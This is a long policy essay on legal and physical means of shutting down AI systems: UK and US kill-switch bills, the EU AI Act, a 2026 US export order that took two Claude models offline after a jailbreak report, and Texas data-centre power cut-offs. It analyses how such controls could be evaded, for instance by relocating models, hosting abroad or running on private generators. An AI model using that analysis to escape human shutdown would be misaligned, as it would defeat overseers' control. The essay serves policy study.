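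Better reporting would make a shutdown power more useful if Parliament ever created one, because ministers cannot act on incidents they don't know about. The bill is close to becoming law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. The government opposes the shutdown power, so the bill is unlikely to include it. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Sobel also planned a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

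### The European Union's power over its market

The EU has gone further in law, though its power is not designed for emergencies. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder steps to reduce a serious risk. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse.

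For a company earning $36.5 billion a year, the maximum EU fine is about $1.1 billion. The maximum American penalty, which accrues daily, would take 55 days to reach that amount, so the EU fine is the bigger threat in a shorter dispute. For a company earning $500 million, the American penalty would match the EU maximum in roughly one day.

The Commission may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests any measure. That suits a long disagreement about a model's safety but not an attack in progress. A provider could also comply by refusing customers in the EU while continuing to run the same model in the United States. Like the American bill, which excludes tests, the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it might not reach a model that escaped from a developer's laboratory before release.

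### What a shutdown law would add

Lieu and Moran's best argument is that developers should have to prepare for an emergency. Their announcement says that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. Other companies' services depend on a leading model, so a developer that waits until an emergency to work out how to stop it will lose valuable time. A duty to prepare would be useful even if the government never issued an order, because the company could use the same switch on its own initiative.

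Supporters also argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares them to a car's brakes, which let it be driven faster. Their argument is plausible for customers such as banks, which may want proof that they can stop an AI agent before they trust it with money. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that is much easier to support than specific triggers and penalties.

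Thierer doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Critics in Arab 48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) note that some attacks by AI systems were discovered only after months, when they were largely over. Suppose an agent does the same amount of damage every day, nobody notices for 60 days, and the company would need another five days to stop it. Even an instant government order on day 60 would prevent only about 8% of the damage. Under the American bill, the company would also have 15 days to report the incident after learning of it. Shutdown orders are therefore most useful against a model that is likely to cause further harm, and faster detection would often prevent more damage than a faster order.

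Thierer also fears abuse. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar concerns that government control over the internet could threaten speech, as Reason notes. The AI bill's safeguards include proportionality, a report to Congress and court review, but two of its triggers are very broad. Complex models often do things that nobody intended, so an official who wanted to pressure a large developer could probably find something that arguably counted as a covered incident. The company would then lose revenue while the official who issued the order considered its petition. The bill gives the government no right to demand unrelated concessions in return for lifting an order, but it states no conditions for lifting one, so such demands would be hard to prove. Fixed expiry dates and a deadline for the court would reduce the danger without slowing the first response.

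Thierer also objects that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient, producing a "false baseline of safety". The risk seems real but manageable for a switch, because Homeland Security could require companies to show regularly that it works. False assurance is harder to avoid when the problem lies outside the company's systems, because an order to an operator is effective only if the operator still controls the model.

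The most serious limitation of these laws, especially for Britain, is their limited reach over systems hosted abroad. The US government has jurisdiction over the companies that own most of the world's AI compute, though Thierer notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. A British minister could close a data centre in Britain, but many models used in Britain run in the United States. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related objection that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. According to Arab 48, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it is better to have off-switches than not, but that British politicians should concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would slow AI development.

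## The June 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026, the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market by imposing an export control under existing law. Anthropic shut both models down within five hours. The government withdrew the control 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. The case is probably the best evidence so far on whether a cut-off can change an AI company's behaviour as well as stop its model.

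### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work.

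Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

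According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success. At 1 p.m. they called to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but the deadline passed with the models still running. Anthropic complied only after a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. with an order backed by criminal penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

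### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners inside the United States, because US rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. It also included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

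The order's terms would have let American customers keep both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests a customer's location but not their nationality, and the order applied to French engineers in California as well as in Paris. Business customers made the problem harder because many connect Anthropic's models to their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned clients that their foreign staff might be using the models indirectly through internal tools or automated agents.

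The penalties also favoured a complete shutdown. If a hasty check had caught 99% of ten million foreign users, it would still have let through 100,000 possible violations, whereas cutting off Americans broke no export rule. A complete shutdown was therefore the safest way to comply, though perhaps not the only one. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

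The shutdown even interrupted safety work by cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### The dispute about the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what the models would enable these users to do. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a fuller public account by the White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when Amodei refused. Nolan also mentions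 a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. No evidence for this is public, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had revealed only minor, already known flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all releases of leading models. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

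The public evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic, although the company ran the comparison itself and the government has published no tests. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself had presented as dangerous. Even a harmless bypass was therefore a reason to look for a worse one. That justified urgent testing, but was a weak reason to ban every foreigner from both models within a day.

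### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

The government began to relax the order on 26 June, after Anthropic committed to work with officials on standards for releasing the two models. Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so Anthropic no longer had to sort users by nationality and only had to check whether an organisation was on the list. An order written this way on 12 June could have let many American customers keep their access. But Fable 5 remained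 blocked, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in his letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity.

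Anthropic gave more detail the same day. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards
- share information quickly about serious jailbreaks
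- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

### What the order compelled and what the talks produced

The order required Anthropic only to deny foreigners access unless it had a licence. American customers lost access because of how Anthropic complied. The classifier and the promises came out of negotiations, though Anthropic was negotiating with its best models switched off.

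Anthropic's clearest concession was the classifier. Officials had asked for a fix before they issued the order. Anthropic built one within weeks, though it still maintained that the jailbreak was minor, and it accepted that the classifier would block more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained about tighter restrictions on coding and basic biology questions.

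The promises are weaker evidence of compulsion. Anthropic had been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years, and it describes the promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Days before the order, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block unacceptably risky models. The government compromised too, by settling for a filter against one technique instead of safeguards that nobody could bypass.

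Hufbauer and colleagues would probably have scored this outcome as a success for sanctions. Pape might have doubted that the concession was significant, but the timing of the classifier is hard to explain without the order. Imposing a cut-off seems to have had modest success after threatening one had failed.

The government kept its leverage afterwards. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change", so keeping those commitments does not fully protect the company. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, notes that the letter gives no criteria for restoring the controls and no right to a hearing or appeal. Lutnick seemed satisfied by September, when he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

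### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal argument is mostly about what crosses the border. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay also describes the choice of regulation as odd, because Lutnick cited a section on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

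*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) comes closest to defending the order. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. That would support controls on particular answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not cover such access.

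The Commerce Department could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains a model on many of another model's answers. According to the Harvard essay, this would probably not be enough. The export rules restrict sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, but they exempt a program's machine-readable code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

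Four House members from both parties also raised procedural objections. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology, what evidence it had, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's designation but was not a party to Legion's suit.

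The critics seem to have the better legal argument, but this made little difference to whether Anthropic complied. The company faced possible criminal penalties that evening, and even a quick court ruling could have taken days or weeks. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore still work if defying it until a judge decides would be worse for the recipient than obeying it.

### Where the customers went

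The order left Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models available, so the simplest replacement for Fable 5 was another Anthropic model. This limited the losses of both Anthropic and its customers.

The evidence that customers left for competitors is weak. On OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from about 21% in the week of Fable 5's release to just under 18% in the last week of June. But total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 6% and stayed above its level before the release. A competing Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out in the week after the order and would have taken some traffic anyway.

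Critics predicted a shift to Chinese models with public weights. The security researcher Niels Provos, quoted in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, said the policy was giving companies around the world a reason to use them. That shift had already begun. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter at about the time of the order. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) found that models with public weights handled 29% of the tokens on its service in June, almost three times their share in April. The order may have encouraged some customers to diversify, but 18 days is too short to tell.

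### A target within easy reach

Few targets would be as easy to coerce as Anthropic. Its staff and assets are largely in the United States, and it was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with the government could have obstructed the share sale. Anthropic also ran the models as a hosted service, so it could withdraw them centrally, and anyone with an account could see that it had.

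A foreign developer would have much less to fear from a Commerce Department letter. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report, so that capability remained available elsewhere however fully Anthropic complied. Models with published weights would also remain beyond the reach of such a letter.

The case also doesn't show what would happen if an American company were determined to resist. Anthropic refused the informal request but announced that it would comply as soon as it had a legal order. A more defiant company might have kept serving selected customers while it fought in court, or let foreign employees keep using the model internally, which officials would have struggled to detect.

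The order may have made other American developers more compliant. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the process less than optimal. OpenAI may have feared a similar letter, but President Trump had also set up a voluntary review process for new models in early June, and delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a product that customers already use.

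## Cutting electricity to data centres

Anthropic's own staff had to take the Claude models offline to carry out the June order. An electricity supplier can cut off a data centre without such cooperation by opening a circuit breaker on the line that feeds it. The site then has only the power it can store or generate. Texas law provides for such cuts, and in July 2026 the state's regulators let an AI data centre connect beside a wind farm only if it could shed its whole load within half an hour.

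### From the control room to the breaker

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. In an emergency, it decides how much demand to cut and instructs the local utilities, which tell their large customers. A data centre's staff then save their work and shut down the servers, or start backup generators. If they miss the deadline, the utility can open the breaker, and Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the Texas law allows this by remote control. A sudden cut can damage equipment and destroy unfinished work, so the threat of one gives staff a good reason to shut down in an orderly way first.

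After cutting the power, the utility can check its meter to confirm that the site has stopped drawing electricity from the grid, but the meter can't show whether the computers are off or running on the site's own generators. This doesn't matter to a grid operator, which only wants to remove the demand. An authority trying to stop an AI model would need someone inside the building to confirm that the computers are off.

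Large data centres are easy to find because the utilities that supply them know where they are. A 75-megawatt supply could run about 60,000 H100 chips at 1.25 kilowatts each, not counting the power needed for cooling. Texas law also requires large customers to tell their utility about any backup generators that can meet at least half of the site's demand. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes a draft rule that would have also required them to report the generators' fuel, permits and how many hours they may run.

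Sites are also slow to replace. An owner could move the chips by lorry, but would then need another large grid connection. ERCOT is studying its first group of large applicants together, in a process called Batch Zero. According to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026), applicants should learn in April 2027 how much power they can have, and a final plan for new power lines is due that autumn.

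Cutting off many sites at once could endanger the grid, because supply would suddenly exceed demand and the two have to stay in balance. ERCOT (2026) found four groups of large customers that could each drop more than 3,200 megawatts at once after an ordinary fault, although none yet uses that much. One group in northern Texas could drop 5,957 megawatts. Spreading that reduction over 30 minutes would lower demand by about 200 megawatts a minute, which would give power stations time to adjust. Texas adopted rules in July that require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, though Utility Dive notes that the rules don't immediately penalise sites that fail to. An authority closing a whole region's data centres would probably have to do it in stages.

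### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas legislators passed the law because they feared blackouts, and nothing in it concerns what a data centre's computers are doing. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri left millions of Texan households without power and killed at least 246 people, while some industrial sites kept their lights on. Data centres then made the power shortage look likely to get worse. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030; the peak in 2024 was 86 gigawatts.

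Texas's Senate Bill 6 (*S.B. No. 6*) took effect in June 2025. Its connection standards apply to new or expanded sites that need more than 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower but not raise. ERCOT must use nearly all the reserves and voluntary reductions it can buy before it may direct a utility to make these sites run their backup generators or cut their use.

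The part that newspapers call a "kill switch" applies when the grid is so short of power that utilities must black out some customers. Before most new customers connect to the high-voltage network after 2025, the utility must have equipment in place to cut them off. Critical gas facilities and industrial sites where a power cut would endanger life are exempt. The law also requires ERCOT to set up a service that pays large customers to reduce their use voluntarily, with at least 24 hours' notice. Data centre companies had lobbied for that much notice before any cut-off, but the law requires it only for the volunteers.

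ERCOT could not easily use these powers against a particular AI developer. The powers apply only during a shortage of electricity, and a Texas regulation, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, requires emergency cuts to be non-discriminatory. An official who wanted to close one company's data centre because of its models would need a different law, such as the amendment British peers have proposed.

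The commission is still writing the detailed rules. On 18 September it adopted connection standards softer than its March draft (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). It gave developers more time to start using their power and dropped a non-refundable fee of $50,000 a megawatt, which would have cost a one-gigawatt site $50 million. In November the commission's staff asked for comments on a standard contract between utilities and large customers.

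### Two data centres behind one wind farm

The first big test of the law was Docket 59220, a case about Goodnight Wind, a wind farm in the Texas Panhandle that can generate up to 265.5 megawatts. Crusoe, a data centre developer working with Google, planned two AI data centres of about 260 megawatts each behind the wind farm's grid connection. The data centres would use the wind farm's output directly and draw the rest of their power from the grid. Crusoe later transferred the second data centre to a company called Ensign.

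An earlier order required the site to shed 265.5 megawatts within 30 minutes when ERCOT declared an emergency. ERCOT wanted the second data centre to shed its full 260 megawatts as well. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that this would bring the total to 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. Crusoe, Ensign and the wind farm's owner called this double counting. They argued that the law was meant to replace the generating capacity the grid had lost to the data centres, and that the first order had already done that.

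The commission sided with ERCOT in late July. It reasoned that if only the first data centre shut down, the second would use the wind power before any of it reached the grid. The table shows the calculation for an hour when the wind farm generates 200 megawatts.

| What is running | Data centres' use | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Both data centres | 525 MW | Supplies 325 MW |
| Only the second | 260 MW | Supplies 60 MW |
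| Neither | 0 | Receives 200 MW |

The commission is right about the flow of power, but its argument is weaker than it seems. If the second data centre had an ordinary connection somewhere else, it would draw 260 megawatts from the grid while the wind farm supplied 200, still leaving the grid 60 megawatts short. The companies could fairly complain that they were being treated more strictly than an ordinary customer of the same size. ERCOT's better argument was that developers could evade the requirement. If a data centre had to shed only as much as its neighbouring generator could produce, a developer could put a 1,000-megawatt site behind a 50-megawatt wind farm and keep 950 megawatts running.

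Crusoe also said it needed at least an hour to shut down safely. Latitude Media quotes its warning of "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and of lost computing work. The commission replied that the grid's needs came first. It did tell ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", so operators cannot count on getting the hour. According to Construction Dive, the order provides for disconnecting operators at a physical breaker if they don't shed the load themselves.

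Another objection was that the law protects only "dispatchable" capacity, meaning power a generator can supply on demand, which a wind farm cannot do. But the law also lets the commission impose reasonable conditions to keep the grid reliable, including cuts in a co-located customer's electricity use. That wording seems broad enough to support the order.

Ensign's complaint about money is harder to dismiss. The data centre gets no payment for shutting down and cannot join the programmes that pay other customers to do so. It would have to disconnect even on a calm day, when the wind farm had no power to send to the grid. Ensign called the arrangement "a massive, free ancillary service", which seems fair, although the companies were getting something else in return.

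### Grid access as the bargaining lever

The commission treated the risk of a shutdown as one that data centres accept voluntarily in exchange for getting power sooner, and a rough calculation shows why they might. A 260-megawatt site could run about 208,000 H100s. At the earlier illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, those chips would bring in $520,000 an hour. Ten hours of emergency shutdowns in a year would cost the site $5.2 million in revenue, while waiting a year for a connection would cost it almost $4.6 billion. Shutdowns would have to do enormous damage to the hardware to make waiting the better choice.

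The state had a lot of leverage because so many developers were waiting. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in August the queue held more than 1,800 projects, with requests totalling over 474 gigawatts. The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of the projects will never be built. In September ERCOT excluded 373 of them from Batch Zero, and the commission's chairman has said that much of the requested demand won't come to Texas. Still, serious developers have to compete with speculative ones for ERCOT's attention.

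This leverage is greatest before the site connects. A developer might agree to any conditions to get connected, then argue once it is operating that hospitals depend on its servers. The commission guarded against this by attaching the conditions to the site, so that they bind any later owner, and by keeping them in place until a review three to five years later.

Batch Zero offers a milder version of the same bargain. Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts but ERCOT can guarantee only 100. The developer can settle for 100, or it can use up to 300 if it always follows ERCOT's instructions, including instructions to cut back. With the second option, the developer accepts a throttle in order to grow. It can also get the larger amount by building generators on the site, but it would then depend less on the grid.

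In August, Governor Greg Abbott used access to the grid to get information from data centres. Some had not complied with a state survey of their power and water use, so Abbott ordered an audit that required every data centre in the queue to disclose its funding, power supply, water needs and ownership. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped giving new data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to start drawing power. In September, Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres.

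The permits resumed in mid-November, once ERCOT had gathered the information on how the projects would affect local communities. The pause on connections was apparently still in place on 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

This is better evidence of compulsion than the Goodnight order, because companies that had held back information seem to have provided it when the state withheld something they needed. But the demand was modest, and a developer would presumably fight much harder against a demand for its model weights. It is also unclear how many of the companies that ignored the survey answered the audit.

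### Power from the customer's side of the meter

A developer could escape this kind of pressure by generating its own power off the grid. On the wider Goodnight campus, besides the data centres behind the wind farm, the developers are building 933 megawatts of gas turbines with no grid connection. If they wired those turbines to the two data centres and had no other use for the power, they could meet the whole 525.5-megawatt obligation without turning off any chips, with about 400 megawatts to spare.

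Texas allows a data centre to switch to backup power when ERCOT tells it to leave the grid. Chris Talley of GridTracker said that a site like Goodnight "now essentially requires full backup capacity", meaning enough to run off the grid for a meaningful period, but he called this an untested assumption. White & Case suggest that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-duration batteries and sites that never connect to the grid. A site relying on batteries alone would have to buy a lot of them, because supplying 260 megawatts for four hours takes 1,040 megawatt-hours of storage.

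Good counts of data centres that could run this way are hard to find, but other large projects in Texas also plan to take power directly from a generator. The developer CyrusOne wants to run a 760-megawatt campus on gas power from Calpine. Amazon wants to use about half the output of the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, and the commission has until 12 December to decide, according to Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter*. ERCOT and the commission's staff have recommended the same 30-minute cut-off there.

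These cases needed the commission's approval because the power stations already served the grid. Senate Bill 6 does not require approval when the generator and the data centre registered together from the start. A developer that builds its own power station can therefore avoid the conditions imposed at Goodnight, although it may wait years for turbines and will pay for them itself.

An authority could still try to shut down a site with its own turbines by cutting off their gas. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's gas utilities, has a rule for cutting deliveries to customers. Like the electricity rules, it is meant for shortages, and the gas utility decides when one has begun. Closing a pipeline valve to stop a particular AI model would again require a new legal power. If the site stored fuel, this would also take longer to shut it down than opening a breaker.

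Environmental permits give the authority less control once the turbines are running. Abbott's halt delayed projects that still needed permits but did not turn off any existing generator. Limits on running hours could matter more in a long dispute. If a permit allowed backup generators to run for 200 hours a year, a site cut off from the grid would reach the limit in a little over eight days. Senate Bill 6 does not excuse a breach of emissions limits, even when ERCOT has told the site to use its generators. But the generators could physically keep running after the 200th hour, so the authority would rely on the owner's fear of prosecution, as with any other order.

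### One site at a time

A power cut stops everything in the building that has no backup. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, has warned that Senate Bill 6 could disconnect sites that serve hospitals, emergency services and banks. An authority could avoid some of this harm by asking a site to cut its power use by, say, 30%. But the operator would choose what to turn off and would probably start with its least valuable work, so the model that worried the authority might be the last thing to stop.

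The operator could also move the model. Suppose a company serves a model from ten equal sites that each run at 90% of capacity. If one site loses power, the other nine can take over its work by running at 100%, and most users will notice nothing. A large training run is harder to move because it needs many chips in one place, but the company could restart it from the last saved copy if it had another cluster of similar size. Anthropic would have struggled to do this at the end of 2025, when perhaps half of its computing capacity was at Amazon's Indiana campus.

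The other sites may also be outside the authority's territory. ERCOT can't instruct a utility in Indiana, and the United States has no single operator that could cut off data centres across the country. In June 2026 federal regulators told six other regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that all six have proposed new rules, which differ on when operators may cut a customer's power. It also reports that the states will keep control over retail electricity service.

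## Power cut-offs used against regions and banned industries

An authority that wants to cut power to a whole region or industry needs many utilities and local officials to carry out its orders. China relied on them when it banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. India's grid operators needed them to make states draw less electricity, both before the two enormous blackouts of July 2012 and again in 2022. South Africa's national power company, Eskom, can cut off a town itself, and threatens to do so when a municipality doesn't pay. Cutting power directly achieves what China and India wanted, which was to stop the mining computers and reduce the states' electricity use. Eskom wants money, which the municipality has to hand over, so its case is the best test of whether a power cut can force compliance.

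### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that repeat a calculation to earn new coins. The hashrate is the number of these calculations per second. China had about half of the world's hashrate before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

The central government announced the crackdown in May 2021, but provincial governments and power companies had to find the mines and disconnect them. In June, officials in Sichuan, a province with plentiful hydropower, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days.

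The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university group that maps bitcoin mining, recorded none in China in July or August, which suggested complete success. But its figure for September rose to 30.47 exahashes (billions of billions of calculations) per second, according to Forkast. By January 2022 China had 21.11% of the world's hashrate, second to the United States with 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

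These figures depend on what miners reveal about their location. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the earnings. Pool operators can see the internet address each miner connects from, and Cambridge adds up location data from a few cooperating pools. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* names BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC among them. If a miner in Sichuan connects through a proxy server in another country, Cambridge counts the machine as being in that country.

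Proxies probably explain much of both the fall to zero and the sudden recovery. Cambridge's researchers thought it physically unlikely that so much equipment had stopped and restarted within weeks. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports their alternative explanation, that miners hid behind foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop. The August figure was therefore a badly misleading measure of the ban's effect.

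However, the ban did shut down a great deal of mining. The network's total hashrate plunged in mid-2021, according to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%*. Proxies could not have caused the drop, because analysts estimate the total from how quickly the network produces new blocks of transactions, wherever the miners are. Many miners then moved abroad, and the United States became the leading country for mining.

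More recent estimates put China's share at 14% in October 2025 (Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*) and 12% in spring 2026 (Hashrate Index figures reported by Bitcoinist). The share is lower than in early 2022, but the network has grown. Twelve per cent of the spring total of 953 exahashes per second is about 114, nearly four times what Cambridge measured in September 2021. The power use of hidden mines has presumably grown much less, because newer machines do more calculations with the same electricity.

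Sales of mining machines also suggest a revival. Coinspeaker reports that Canaan, a Chinese manufacturer, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Some buyers may have shipped their machines abroad, but this evidence doesn't depend on internet addresses.

The ban ended China's dominance and drove the remaining miners into hiding, which is a substantial success for an order to stop an activity. But the hidden mines still needed electricity, so some local suppliers or officials must have failed to notice them or chosen to ignore them, even though few people in China can openly defy the central government.

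### How India controls what its states draw

Each Indian state has a schedule that sets how much electricity it may take from the shared grid. A regional dispatch centre watches the flows and can order a state to take less. The state's own dispatch centre passes the order to distribution companies, whose staff open the breakers on feeders, the lines that supply particular districts. In 2012, operators worked mostly by hand and on site, according to the Enquiry Committee (2012) that the Indian government set up after that year's blackouts.

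The Indian state of Haryana told the national electricity regulator, the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC), that it took 20 to 30 minutes to reduce demand after a warning. The hearing record, CERC's *Petition No. 125/MP/2012* (2012), also shows that states drew more power than scheduled early that year, even when the grid was seriously short of power. Haryana exceeded its schedule by 51%, Rajasthan by 18% and Uttarakhand by 11%.

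Haryana blamed faults at two new power stations and a shortage of coal. These were real difficulties, but its officials also had a strong incentive to disobey the order, because opening the breakers would certainly cut power to homes in Haryana, while the danger of ignoring it was uncertain and shared by all of northern India.

India tried to correct this incentive with a price. The grid is meant to run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. States that took more power than scheduled paid an "unscheduled interchange" charge, which rose as the frequency fell, and states that took less received a payment. *Heavy penalty for power over drawl from April 2* (Gupta, 2012) reported that in March 2012 CERC announced surcharges of 20% when the frequency was below 49.7 hertz and 40% when it was below 49.5. CERC also narrowed the range of permitted frequencies,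 and opponents went to court. One petition, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, claimed that the narrower range had lengthened power cuts from 10 hours to 14.

The Enquiry Committee thought the charges had helped at first, but it found that states drawing too much power often didn't pay them. Some utilities also cut off their own customers to earn the payment for drawing less.

The fines were small too. The law capped the penalty for disobeying a regional centre at 1.5 million rupees, less than $30,000 at the time. Haryana said the average interchange charge in April 2012 was 2.14 rupees per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a state drawing 300 megawatts too much would owe as much as the maximum fine after about two hours and twenty minutes.

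### The blackouts of July 2012

In the early hours of 30 July, northern India was importing about 5,700 megawatts. Many transmission lines were out of service, which left one main line between the western and northern grids. The regional centre told the northern states to reduce demand to relieve the line. Their logbooks recorded that they had done so, but the committee found the flow on the line had hardly changed.

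At 2:33 a.m. a protective device registered the heavy load on the line as a fault and disconnected the line. Other lines then failed, and the northern grid collapsed while it was supplying about 36,000 megawatts. A similar sequence the next afternoon brought down three regional grids and cut off about 48,000 megawatts.

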